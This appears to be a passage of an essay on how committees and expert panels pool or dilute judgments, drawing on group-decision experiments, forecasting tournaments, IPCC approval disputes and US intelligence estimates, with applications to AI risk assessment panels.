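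In a 1985 experiment that simulated a political caucus, Garold Stasser and William Titus tested whether groups uncover hidden profiles, where members can identify the best option only by pooling what they know. Each participant read only part of the information about the candidates, chosen so that the best candidate looked worse than a rival. The groups tended to choose whoever most members had favoured beforehand, and their discussions focused on facts that everyone already had.

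Simple probability partly explains why groups are more likely to discuss facts that everyone knows than facts that only one member knows. If each member of a five-person panel has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all five know will come up 83 percent of the time, and a fact that only one person knows will come up 30 percent of the time.

A 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod covered 65 studies of hidden profiles. Groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when members held different pieces of the information than when everyone had all of it, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. Larger groups talked for longer but spent more of the discussion on information everyone already had. The studies show that ordinary discussion is bad at correcting a mistaken majority, but they don't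 show how often real panels go wrong, because the experimenters arranged the evidence so that most members would start with the wrong answer.

Repetition makes the problem worse. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* (Fiedler, Hofferbert and Wöllert, 2018) reports three experiments in which people gave extra weight to information they heard more than once, even after a warning to ignore the repetition and even when the same speaker had repeated the point. A panel that hears four colleagues cite the same reassuring test may treat it as four pieces of evidence. Warning the members is unlikely to be enough, so an organiser should ask each assessor to list, before the meeting, any evidence that the others may not have seen. In the invented example, this would put the fifth assessor's test log on the agenda.

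### Seeing other people's answers

Groups can also lose accuracy just by seeing one another's estimates. In 2011, Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 people factual questions and let them revise their answers after seeing either the average answer or everyone's answers. The answers moved closer together, but the group as a whole did not become more accurate, and participants grew more confident. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes how members of a crowd that starts with a bias can gather around the wrong value and mistake their agreement for accuracy.

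*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) tested what happens when people also talk to each other, in an experiment on 5,180 people at a public event in Buenos Aires in 2015.

1. Everyone privately answered eight general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, with 20 seconds for each.
2. Groups of five discussed four of the questions and had one minute to agree on each answer.
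3. Everyone privately answered all eight questions again.

The main comparison used the 280 groups with complete answer sheets. The average of four group answers had an error 49 percent smaller than the average of all 1,400 members' initial answers. Second answers to questions the groups had not discussed were less than 3 percent more accurate than the first ones, so discussion caused most of the gain.

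The advantage came from combining several groups. One group's answer was no better than the average of its five members' initial answers, and two groups together did no better than the average of their ten members' initial answers. Discussion brought answers within each group closer together but moved the groups' answers further apart, so averaging across groups cancelled more of the errors. A company might get this benefit from three separate panels of five, but not from one panel of fifteen.

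The second private answers were also more accurate overall than the agreed group answers, although the result varied by question. This supports asking for a second private estimate, as the IDEA protocol does. However, Navajas and colleagues gave participants only a minute to discuss each general-knowledge question. They limited their conclusion to such questions, where people can easily tell whether an answer is right and have no motive to vote strategically.

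### Forecasting teams

Forecasting tournaments come closer to the work of a risk assessor, because participants estimate the probability of future events. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports experiments from a two-year tournament sponsored by a research agency of the US intelligence community. Participants forecast 199 outcomes, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012, and could update their forecasts until each question closed.

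In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned some people to work alone, others to work alone while seeing the spread of other people's forecasts, and others to join online teams of up to 25. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst. Someone who gives an event a 90 percent chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't.

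People who saw others' forecasts did better than people who worked entirely alone, and teams did better still. The team advantage held in the second year. That year, the researchers also put the 60 best performers from the first year into five elite teams and called them "superforecasters". The table shows average Brier scores in the second year, by how long a question had been open. The trained forecasters had taken a 45-minute course in probability.

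| Second-year forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Team members helped one another by sharing news articles, explaining their reasoning and offering encouragement. Members who commented more were more accurate. But the teams also received extra instruction in giving constructive criticism and keeping high standards of evidence, so the gain didn't come from conversation alone. The superforecasters' lead partly reflects their ability, since the researchers had selected them for it. The scores measure the average accuracy of individual forecasters, so they don't show whether a team beats the pooled forecast of the same number of people working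 alone.

Teams did badly on at least one rare event. In September 2011 the researchers asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20 percent and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. In December a Chinese fisherman fatally stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, equivalent to a constant forecast of about 15 percent. Untrained people working alone scored 1.31, equivalent to about 19 percent. This one result doesn't show that the teams were bad forecasters, and 15 percent may have been a sensible estimate.

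### Separate panels and grant reviews

Grant reviewers seldom learn whether they were right, so researchers test whether separate panels agree. In a 2017 study, Elizabeth Pier and colleagues had four panels of experienced US National Institutes of Health reviewers score the same pool of applications. Discussion increased agreement within each panel but reduced agreement between panels. An applicant's result therefore depended partly on which panel read the proposal, even though each panel could feel that its discussion had settled the matter.

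*Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that panel discussion moves only 10 to 13 percent of proposals across the funding line. Discussion matters most to those applicants, but agreement within the panel doesn't show whether the changes were improvements.

Academic conference committees can also disagree about the same papers. The machine learning conference NeurIPS twice sent the same submissions to two separately staffed committees. Arbuzov reports that about half of the papers one committee accepted were rejected by the other (49.5 percent in 2014 and 50.6 percent in 2021). A chair who saw only one committee's decisions could not detect this disagreement.

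### Voting, discussion and forced consensus

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that compared several formats, using both people and AI models as judges. The judges chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, read a debate in which one AI model argued for each statement, and then chose again.

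Individual human judges were 41 percent correct before reading the debate and 58 percent correct after. Combining people's answers by majority vote gave 43 percent before and 62.5 percent after, and weighting the votes by the judges' confidence gave 46 and 65 percent. Other participants discussed the question in small groups after reading the debate, but this did not improve their accuracy, which was 63 percent before the discussion and 62 percent after. The results favour voting over group discussion, but the comparison is only suggestive because the researchers calculated the voting results from existing answers and did not run separate voting groups.

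The AI panels showed the risk of requiring consensus more clearly. The researchers prompted some AI judges to start with a true general belief about the topic and others with a false one. In panels of three copies of the same model, accuracy was 54 percent after voting, 50 percent after open discussion and 44 percent when the judges had to agree. Judges in the minority gave up their answer 25 percent of the time in open discussion and 54 percent when the panel had to reach consensus. When most judges started with the true belief, requiring consensus cut accuracy from 93 to 82 percent.

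Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge AI panels from 58 to 64 percent when the panels mixed different models. When all seven judges were identical, accuracy fell from 51 to 48 percent, a drop small enough to be chance. In the identical panels, minority judges who started with the true belief abandoned the right answer more often than minority judges who started with a false belief adopted it. The reverse was true in the mixed panels. The judges' starting beliefs came from prompts, so the percentages may not carry over to human committees. Still, requiring a committee to agree on a common text puts similar pressure on a lone dissenter.

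### Why the findings conflict

Some of the conflict comes from the difference between individual accuracy and the accuracy of the group's average. Suppose three people guess 60, 100 and 170 when the right answer is 100. Their average is 110. If all three switch to 110 after seeing the average, the mean individual error falls from about 37 to 10, but the group's average is still off by 10. This can explain why people who saw others' forecasts did better in the tournament while Lorenz's crowds did not become more accurate as a whole. A company that relies on one person's estimate should want that person to see what others think. An organiser who plans to average the estimates has more reason to keep them independent.

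Writing down estimates before talking doesn't guarantee a good discussion. Participants in both Lorenz's experiment and Navajas and colleagues' answered privately first, but only Navajas's experiment improved the group's accuracy. The difference may be that Navajas's participants, in Buenos Aires, exchanged reasons as well as numbers. In a laboratory repeat with 100 students, participants rated "we shared arguments and reasoned together" 7.7 out of 10 on average as a description of how they reached agreement. Early opinions can also mislead a group, as in the hidden-profile experiments, where groups tended to settle on the early favourite. A private record is useful because the organiser can average the original views and see who changed their mind.

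*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. Whether social influence helped or hurt depended on how the initial estimates were distributed and how much of the influence came from a few central people. A dominant expert can therefore improve one panel and mislead another, depending on its members' initial estimates.

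Discussion should also work better when a person who is right can prove it. Someone who remembers a relevant fact about the Eiffel Tower can quickly persuade four strangers, but a grant reviewer can't prove that a proposal will lead to a discovery. When nobody can prove who is right, members may come to agree simply because they have heard the same arguments.

Finally, members need to have something new to tell one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that members with the same information and ways of reasoning have little to gain from deliberation. Diverse members gain more, but their judgments become less independent as they share sources. In hidden-profile groups, members hold useful information that the others lack but often fail to mention it, so the organiser's questions matter as much as the choice of members.

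### Judgments that may never be scored

An AI risk assessor may never learn whether an estimate was right. Suppose one assessor puts the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe at 2 percent and another puts it at 8 percent. If no catastrophe happens, the outcome fits both estimates. Even if every new model carried the same independent risk, it would take eleven harmless releases to double the odds favoring the 2 percent estimate over the 8 percent one, and 48 to raise them twentyfold.

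The gains in the forecasting tournament are therefore the hardest to transfer. Mellers and colleagues attribute their forecasters' good calibration partly to clear feedback, and compare them with weather forecasters and expert bridge players, who also learn their results repeatedly. Predicting the results of safety tests would give a developer's assessors some of this practice. Scoring those predictions would also help the developer estimate how strongly the assessors' errors correlate, though errors about a catastrophe might follow a different pattern.

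The findings about hidden information carry over more easily, because an organiser can check what a panel discussed without knowing the right answer. For example, if one assessor has seen a worrying log, the organiser can find out whether the others read it before giving their final estimates.

An organiser can also compare the conclusions of two or three panels that never meet. If one panel puts the risk at 1 percent and another at 20 percent, the decision-maker learns that at least one of them is far off, before any disaster has happened. Agreement is weaker evidence that the panels are right, because they may have read the same misleading test results.

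## Do committees water down conclusions? The climate panel's record

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has published consensus reports on climate change since 1990, long enough to compare some of its forecasts with what happened. Some critics call it alarmist, and others accuse it of playing down the danger. People also often compare the United Nations' new scientific panel on AI with the IPCC (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025, *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*).

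### How the IPCC works

The IPCC has 195 member governments and does no research of its own. Volunteer scientists assess published studies in three working groups, which cover the physical science, the impacts of climate change, and mitigation (ways to cut emissions).

Governments agree on an outline and nominate authors. Chapter teams write a first draft for expert reviewers and a second for experts and governments, and they must respond to every comment. The latest full assessment involved 782 authors and almost 200,000 review comments, according to *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency*. Each working group produces a full report of perhaps 2,000 pages, a Technical Summary, and a Summary for Policymakers of about 30 pages. Governments accept the full report without editing it, but they approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line, with the authors present to reject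 any wording that the full report does not support.

The climate panel uses two scales to describe uncertainty. On the likelihood scale, "very likely" means a probability of at least 90 percent, "likely" at least 66 percent and "unlikely" at most 33 percent. The confidence scale runs from very low to very high, depending on how good the evidence is and how well it agrees. The panel can therefore report the chance of an event separately from the quality of the evidence, much as GRADE separates the strength of medical advice from the quality of the studies. A "likely" range still leaves up to a one-in-three chance that the true figure lies outside it.

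The panel's scientists may weaken a conclusion by settling on cautious wording before governments see it, and governments may then cut it or make it vaguer.

### Caution among the scientists

In *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues accused the IPCC of the first kind of dilution. Michael Oppenheimer had been a lead author of several IPCC reports. The four researchers argued that seeking consensus puts the focus on the expected outcome, which policymakers then remember as a number, while more extreme possibilities get overlooked. In passages that Grist reprinted, they conceded that the IPCC's chapters explained the uncertainties, but wrote that the summaries often left out the caveats or made them cryptic.

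Oppenheimer and colleagues cited early forecasts of damage to the ozone layer as a precedent. The forecasts relied on models that left out certain chemical reactions, which most researchers had discounted. Those reactions turned out to cause the Antarctic ozone hole, which scientists reported in 1985. Oppenheimer and colleagues suggested that smaller groups, perhaps competing teams, should write short reports on particular dangers.

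In *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) proposed that this happens because scientists value restraint, and so demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. They call this "erring on the side of least drama". They think scientists particularly fear exaggerating, whereas a general fear of being wrong would produce errors in both directions.

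In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring, because they had measured high levels of a chlorine compound linked to ozone loss. The late winter was warmer than expected, no hole formed, and newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf. A spokesman then said that NASA would issue no further press release until it had "a complete story to tell". Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic hole, told Brysse's team that scientists' best guesses for many IPCC scenarios had been worse than the published ones. He was describing other people's private views, so his testimony is only suggestive.

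Past forecasts partly support the argument. In its 2001 report, the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Temperatures, however, stayed within the projected range, and the IPCC's first report had overestimated both warming and sea-level rise.

The climate scientists' blog RealClimate (2019) attributed the same examples to a preference for quantitative over qualitative reasoning, rather than to a dislike of drama. Scientists who dislike drama would leave out alarming numbers, whereas scientists who trust only calculation would leave out any number their models could not produce, including reassuring ones. Sea-level rise, the best-documented case, fits both explanations.

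### Sea-level rise, 2007 to 2021

Ice sheets raise the sea when their surfaces melt and when their glaciers slide into the ocean faster. By 2007, scientists could calculate the melting reasonably well but not the sliding. After a large floating ice shelf on the Antarctic Peninsula broke up in 2002, the glaciers behind it sped up, and existing models captured neither effect. West Antarctica alone holds enough ice to raise the sea by about 5 metres.

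Brysse and colleagues describe four options that the authors of the 2007 report had:

1. Use the existing models and attach warnings.
2. Present several rough estimates and discuss how credible each one was.
3. Leave out any acceleration and call the result a probable lower bound.
4. Assume that the sliding would continue at roughly its recent rate.

The panel chose the fourth option and published a range of 18 to 59 centimetres of sea-level rise by the end of the century. The ice sheets contributed little to it, according to figures in RealClimate (2007). In the warmest scenario, the best estimates were 28 centimetres from the expansion of warming seawater, 12 from mountain glaciers, and minus 3 from the balance of snowfall and melting on the ice sheets. Observations suggested that faster sliding of the ice sheets had recently added between 0 and 0.7 millimetres a year. At the midpoint of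 that range, sliding would add about 3 centimetres over 95 years, which cancels the minus 3 and leaves a total of about 40 centimetres.

The authors disclosed the gap in their summary, which noted that sliding could add another 10 to 20 centimetres if it increased with temperature, and that they could not exclude larger values. *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), a letter in the journal *Science*, called several of Oppenheimer and colleagues' statements misleading, and several authors told Brysse's team that they had made the best judgment possible at the time. Peer-reviewed estimates of rapid ice loss barely existed, so this is a good defence of the text, but it is a weaker defence of the range, which treated a change the authors could not forecast as no change. The top of the range was also lower than the 88 centimetres in the 2001 report, partly because the two reports calculated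 their ranges differently. A reader comparing the numbers would have concluded that the danger had shrunk, just as scientists were growing less sure about the ice.

Scientists writing outside the committee could publish more alarming figures, though not always better ones. In 2007 James Hansen, a NASA climate scientist, blamed "scientific reticence" for hiding the danger. As an illustration, he supposed that the ice sheets would add 1 centimetre to sea level in the decade from 2005 and that this amount would double every ten years, giving a rise of about 5 metres by 2095. Satellite estimates published in 2023 put the ice sheets' contribution at about 1 millimetre a year between 2016 and 2020, half the rate his illustration implies for its second decade. In 2008 Tad Pfeffer and colleagues estimated that a total sea-level rise of 2 metres by 2100 was physically possible but that about 80 centimetres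 was more plausible. RealClimate (2008) called their study the first real attempt to set limits on rapid ice loss.

Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall (2013) used structured elicitation, combining ice-sheet specialists' separate estimates with weights from Cooke's method. The median was 29 centimetres of sea-level rise from the ice sheets alone by 2100, with a 5 percent chance of more than 84. Hylke de Vries and Roderik van de Wal (2015) reanalysed the same answers with a method that took more account of the experts' disagreement, and got a high-end figure of 53 centimetres. Bamber and colleagues repeated the exercise with 22 experts in 2019. For a world 5°C warmer, the median was 51 centimetres and the 95th percentile was 178.

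In its 2021 report, the IPCC projected a likely sea level rise of 63 to 101 centimetres by 2100 under very high emissions. It separately described a low-likelihood, high-impact outcome, based partly on the 2019 elicitation, in which the rise approached 2 metres. The IPCC wrote that this could not be ruled out and marked it as low confidence.

| Year | Source | What the estimate covers | Rise by about 2100 |
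|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | IPCC | All causes | 9–88 cm |
| 2007 | IPCC | All causes, with no acceleration in sliding | 18–59 cm |
| 2013 | Bamber and Aspinall | Ice sheets only | Median 29 cm, 95th percentile 84 cm |
| 2019 | Bamber and colleagues | Ice sheets only, 5°C of warming | Median 51 cm, 95th percentile 178 cm |
| 2021 | IPCC | All causes, very high emissions | Likely 63–101 cm, but nearly 2 m not ruled out |

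The ranges in the table do not all cover the same probability, so only large differences between them are meaningful. Still, the 2021 summary shows that a committee can publish an alarming possibility and get governments to approve it. This took fourteen years, and it helped that outside researchers had by then supplied a number to cite. The label "low confidence" describes the evidence, but a hurried minister may take it to mean that the outcome is improbable.

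### What governments deleted in Berlin

In April 2014, delegates from 107 countries met in Berlin to approve the summary on mitigation. John Broome, an Oxford moral philosopher and a lead author, described the session in *At the IPCC*. The draft appeared on a screen one sentence at a time, and delegates proposed amendments. The chairman approved a sentence only when the full report supported it and no country still objected. If each delegation had an independent 1 percent chance of objecting to any given sentence, about two sentences in three would meet an objection.

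Figures in the draft grouped countries by income. They showed that emissions from upper-middle-income countries, including China and Brazil, had soared in the previous decade. Emissions from high-income countries had stagnated (RealClimate, 2014). Governments were then preparing for the 2015 Paris climate talks, and emerging economies feared that the figures would weaken their position. A coalition led by Saudi Arabia insisted on deleting the figures.

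The authors asked to keep at least a reference to the figures in the full report, and Saudi Arabia objected to that too. The Netherlands offered to add a footnote recording its objection to the deletion, which IPCC rules allow, but the delegates did not take up the offer. The argument was still going on at 4:15 a.m., and in the end the delegates deleted every reference to any part of the report that mentioned income groups.

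The section on international cooperation lost even more. *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (Stavins, 2014) reproduces a letter of complaint from Robert Stavins, the Harvard economist who co-led the underlying chapter. The organisers gave a small group of delegates and authors two hours, starting at about 11 pm, to agree on a text. The group removed almost 75 percent of the section, in some cases because only one or two countries objected. Several delegates in the room were negotiators in the treaty talks that the section evaluated, which Stavins called an "irreconcilable conflict of interest". These delegates could veto text in Berlin, whereas the JNC 8 panel on blood pressure barred members with a conflict from voting on the affected question.

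The three co-chairs answered Stavins in IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2 (International Cooperation)* (2014). They pointed out that the authors had agreed to the final text and that governments had not changed the chapters or the Technical Summary, which still contained everything deleted from the summary. Broome accepts both points, but observes that hardly anyone reads 2,000 pages and that the summary could not give the complete picture as the authors saw it. The approval process added no false statements to the summary, but a minister who relied on it would not have learned where emissions were rising fastest.

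Authors have some power to resist deletions. When one delegate warned that his delegation was close to deleting the section on ethics, Broome and his colleagues replied that they would then no longer be authors of the summary and could tell the press what they liked. A shortened version of the section survived. In *A philosopher at the IPCC*, Broome suggests that the authors might also have saved the figures by jointly threatening to withdraw their names, but they did not organise a threat because it was 4:30 am, they were scattered around the room and some were asleep.

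Preparation also helps a committee keep its conclusions. *Changing climate change* describes the 2013 dispute over the carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide that people can emit before warming passes a given limit. China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed references to cumulative emissions. The panel's authors had heard about the opposition in advance and made sure they could support each sentence. The carbon budget was reportedly the last part of the summary to win approval, but it stayed in.

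### How typical was Berlin?

In *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016) compared successive drafts to see how review and approval usually change the text. Recent summaries had grown by 17 to 53 percent and become somewhat easier to read, but politically sensitive passages shrank when governments could not agree on them. One of the four researchers, Chris Field, was not a neutral judge, because he had co-chaired a working group and called the process "a little jewel" in Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* A longer text may also be vaguer, because delegates often add caveats.

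Individual disputes have gone both ways. During the approval of the 2023 summary, Saudi Arabia asked to delete the word "adverse" from a phrase about climate impacts, but the delegates kept it, according to Quartz. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reports that Finland wanted to name fossil fuels as the root cause, but Saudi Arabia objected and the line stayed out.

Defenders of approval argue that governments cannot easily disown findings they have accepted word by word. *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics in the latest summary* (Pidcock, 2014) quotes Navroz Dubash and two other 2014 report authors, who made this case after the Berlin meeting, writing that approval is "precisely what makes the IPCC distinct" from other technical reports. De Pryck, in *Governmental Approval*, agrees that the procedure is a main reason for the IPCC's standing among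 policymakers, and adds that most government comments make the text clearer. But governments can still distance themselves from findings they have approved. After approving a 2018 summary on 1.5°C of warming, the United States stated for the record that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. Later that year it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in refusing to "welcome" the report at the UN climate talks.

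De Pryck also notes that countries may record their disagreement in a footnote, but delegates dislike seeing their country named in the summary and usually ask to put their reservations in the minutes instead. Readers of the approved summary see few signs of the dispute.

### The Himalayan glacier error

Caution also has a practical defence, because one exaggeration can damage trust in a panel more than many understatements. In the 2007 report on impacts, a chapter gave a very high likelihood that the Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate. The date came from a report by the campaign group WWF, which relied on a magazine article. Glaciers that size could not melt so fast. Reviewers had questioned the passage, but it stayed in, and in January 2010 the IPCC acknowledged that the claim was poorly substantiated. According to *What Can Be Learned from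 Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees*, the error helped amplify sceptics' distrust and prompted the IPCC to change its procedures.

The mistake appeared in a chapter, which governments do not edit, and not in the Summary for Policymakers. This is evidence that close scrutiny catches errors, though an editor who insisted on an answer to the reviewers would have caught this one without the help of hostile delegates.

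In 2010 the UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, which represents national science academies, to review the panel's procedures. The council judged the assessment process successful overall. It recommended stronger powers for review editors, clearer rules on unpublished sources, a policy on conflicts of interest, and documentation that authors had considered the full range of scientific views. It also found that the 2007 summary on impacts had assigned high confidence to statements that were vague or had little supporting evidence. Vague wording is a subtle form of dilution, because a committee can raise its stated confidence by making its claims less specific. "Warming will affect many species" deserves more confidence than "warming will eliminate a fifth of species by 2080" because it is much harder to prove wrong.

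Critics have also accused the IPCC of exaggerating its conclusions. In 2014 the economist Richard Tol took his name off the summary on impacts because he found it too "alarmist", according to a news report that Countercurrents reprinted. The *Wall Street Journal* claimed that the IPCC had "sexed up" the same summary, which the IPCC denied (IPCC, 2014).

A panel that has been through such attacks has good reason to fear overstating a risk, but understatement may do its readers more harm. In the example of the five assessors, a company that wrongly continued did ten times as much harm as one that wrongly stopped. An assessor who worries mainly about raising false alarms has nearly the opposite priorities.

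### The dispute over the next assessment

Governments also control the timetable, and they have failed at six meetings in a row to agree on when to publish the seventh assessment. Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want all three working groups to report in 2028, in time for the second global stocktake, a review of progress under the Paris Agreement that ends late that year. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted. They argue that more time would protect scientific rigour, lighten the burden of review and allow wider participation (Basu, 2026, *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*).

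*Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) sets out the four schedules that delegates in Addis Ababa had before them by October 2026. The fastest would deliver the last report in September 2028 and the slowest in July 2029. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that the chair, Jim Skea, suspended the meeting without a decision and called it a "profound disappointment". According to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026), governments meeting online on December 4 agreed on a budget for 2027 but postponed the timetable to a meeting in Singapore in March. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the working group on physical science, called the IPCC's upbeat press release "misleading".

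A late report can still be frank, but if it arrives after the decision, it influences that decision no more than a vague one would. Governments have also postponed a proposed expert meeting on high-impact events and tipping points, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Delays and Disagreements*. The 2007 report was weakest on that subject.

### How could anyone measure dilution?

Dilution shows up only against a standard outside the published report. The climate record offers three, each with a flaw.

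One way to test whether a panel waters down its conclusions is to compare its projections with what happened. If they are repeatedly too low, something is pushing them down. But outcomes take years to arrive, and errors can cancel out. Torbjörn Törnqvist and colleagues (2025) found that the IPCC's mid-1990s projection of almost 8 centimetres of sea-level rise over the next 30 years was close to the 9 that occurred, although the panel had underestimated the ice sheets' share by more than 2 centimetres. A low projection may also have been the best reading of the evidence at the time, in which case the panel was unlucky rather than timid.

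Another way to check for watering down is to compare the text that entered the Berlin meeting with the text that left it. Anyone can do this, and Stavins published both versions of his section. The comparison isolates the effect of governments but misses whatever the authors cut beforehand, so a draft that passes approval with few changes may already have lost its strongest sentences. De Pryck reports that authors and officials look for governments' "red lines" in advance, which may lead to self-censorship. *Defogging Climate Change Communication*, which draws on one lead author's experience, suggests that authors may also avoid clear statements after critical review comments.

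The most direct way to test for dilution is to compare the panel's conclusions with what experts believe in private. In a 2014 survey by Benjamin Horton and colleagues, 90 sea-level researchers gave a likely rise of 70 to 120 centimetres by 2100 under high emissions. The IPCC's range, published a year earlier, was 52 to 98 centimetres. Dilution could explain the gap, but the respondents did not write the IPCC report, and people worried about sea level may have been more willing to reply. A cleaner test would survey the report's writers before they began to negotiate.

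AI developers and governments could easily run that test. An organiser would ask each member of a risk panel for a private probability estimate before the first meeting, seal the answers, and publish them without names beside the agreed text. Anyone reading the five assessors' agreed sentence, "the risk is low", would see that one of them had put it at 30 percent. Members might still hold back, since an employee can censor a number as easily as a sentence, and they may shade their answers if they know the figures will be published. The figures would at least show how much the drafting had changed.

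## Does dissent reach the decision-maker? The record of intelligence estimates

US intelligence agencies write joint judgments, called National Intelligence Estimates, on questions such as whether another country is building nuclear weapons. An agency that disagrees can put its own view in the text under its own name, and agencies have done so for decades. Countries that object to a sentence in an IPCC summary can similarly ask for a footnote saying so, but they seldom do. Because the government has declassified some old estimates, readers can check whether the dissenting agencies were right and whether anybody listened to them.

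### How agencies agree on an estimate

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) describes the usual steps:

1. An officer of the National Intelligence Council, the body that manages estimates, outlines the questions and has someone write a draft.
2. Specialists at each agency read the draft and comment on it.
3. The agencies' representatives meet to settle a common text, without unnecessary hedging. Anyone who objects to a passage tries to persuade the others and, if that fails, may write a dissenting footnote.
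4. Outside experts usually review the text, and the estimate includes a summary of their views.
5. The heads of the agencies approve the final version, typically on the day they receive it.

The whole process tends to take three to six months, but during the Suez crisis of 1956 the agencies finished in a few hours, starting from a draft written in about 30 minutes.

An intelligence estimate was formally the work of a chaired panel, though it looks like a committee assessment. It belonged to the Director of Central Intelligence, who ran the CIA and, until 2005, coordinated the other agencies. Sherman Kent, who from 1952 to 1967 led the office that produced estimates, wrote that the agency chiefs could not outvote the director. They could accept his findings or record another view in a footnote. So an agency could not delete another agency's objection, or remove a sentence it disliked as a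 government can at the IPCC.

### "A serious possibility"

The right to dissent helps only people who know they disagree. In March 1951 the agencies had to judge whether the Soviet Union's allies would invade Yugoslavia, whose communist government had broken with Moscow. They agreed that an attack that year "should be considered a serious possibility".

Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, whose staff had taken it to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates, who had all approved the sentence, what they had meant. One had meant a 20 percent chance, another 80, and the rest fell in between. Nobody had written a dissenting footnote, because neither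 the Board nor its readers could see the disagreement from the phrase.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, proposed a fixed vocabulary in which "almost certain" would mean about 93 percent, "probable" about 75, "chances about even" about 50, "probably not" about 30 and "almost certainly not" about 7. Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", objected that this gave ordinary language a bogus precision. Kent gave up hope of printing a chart of the terms at the back of every estimate. When the CIA surveyed analysts and policy officials about such expressions, "serious possibility" was among those with no consensus. Analysts most often put it at 60 percent and officials at 70, but only about half of each group answered within ten points of its most common figure.

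### Cuba, 1962

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union was shipping large amounts of military equipment to Cuba. On September 19, US intelligence agencies approved a special estimate concluding that the Soviets mainly wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attack. They wrote that basing medium-range nuclear missiles on the island would bring military advantages but would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date", according to the text in the State Department's *Telegram 78480 from McCone, September 19*.

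The CIA's director, John McCone, disagreed. On August 29 a U-2 spy plane had photographed launch sites being built for anti-aircraft missiles. McCone, who was in France on his honeymoon, reasoned that such expensive defences made sense only if they were there to hide something, such as ballistic missiles. The State Department's *Editorial Note* lists the cables in which he repeated this argument on September 7, 10, 13 and 16. His deputy, Marshall Carter, answered that the estimators still found other explanations more reasonable. On September 20, the day after the agencies approved the estimate, McCone asked for "most careful consideration" of its claim that the Soviets would not take such a risk. On October 14 a U-2 photographed the ballistic missile sites.

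The estimate was formally McCone's, but its conclusions do not include his view. The procedure let agency chiefs dissent from the director but made no provision for a director who was abroad and disagreed with his own staff. He could have overruled them, but he sent advice instead of an order.

McCone's warning reached senior officials by word of mouth. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of conversation between Carter and Hilsman, October 16*, Carter reported that Secretary of State Dean Rusk had told a meeting the missiles were no surprise, because McCone had alerted them in mid-August. Officials had a verbal warning from the director and a formal document that contradicted it.

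Kent (1964) defended the estimators in *A Crucial Estimate Relived*. Observers in Cuba had sent a thousand or more reports over six months. Kent thought that two or three of them should have made the estimators reconsider, but none of those had arrived by September 19. Without direct evidence, the estimators relied on the Soviet Union's record of caution. Kent wrote that they missed the decision because they could not believe that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would make such a mistake. He also opposed simply listing the worst that an enemy could do, because he thought readers would either stop paying attention or panic.

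This is a reasonable defence of the judgment, since McCone was working from a hunch and a director who always feared the worst would also have been right that autumn. It is a weaker defence of the text, which could have told readers that McCone drew the opposite conclusion from the same anti-aircraft sites. He was also asking for more reconnaissance flights, which could have tested his view. No U-2 crossed western Cuba, where the first missile sites turned up, between August 29 and October 14, partly because officials feared losing a plane to the new defences.

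Kent described well how people cling to comforting hypotheses. Smith (2007) replied in *The Perils of Analysis* that being aware of such traps is not enough.

### Team B, 1976

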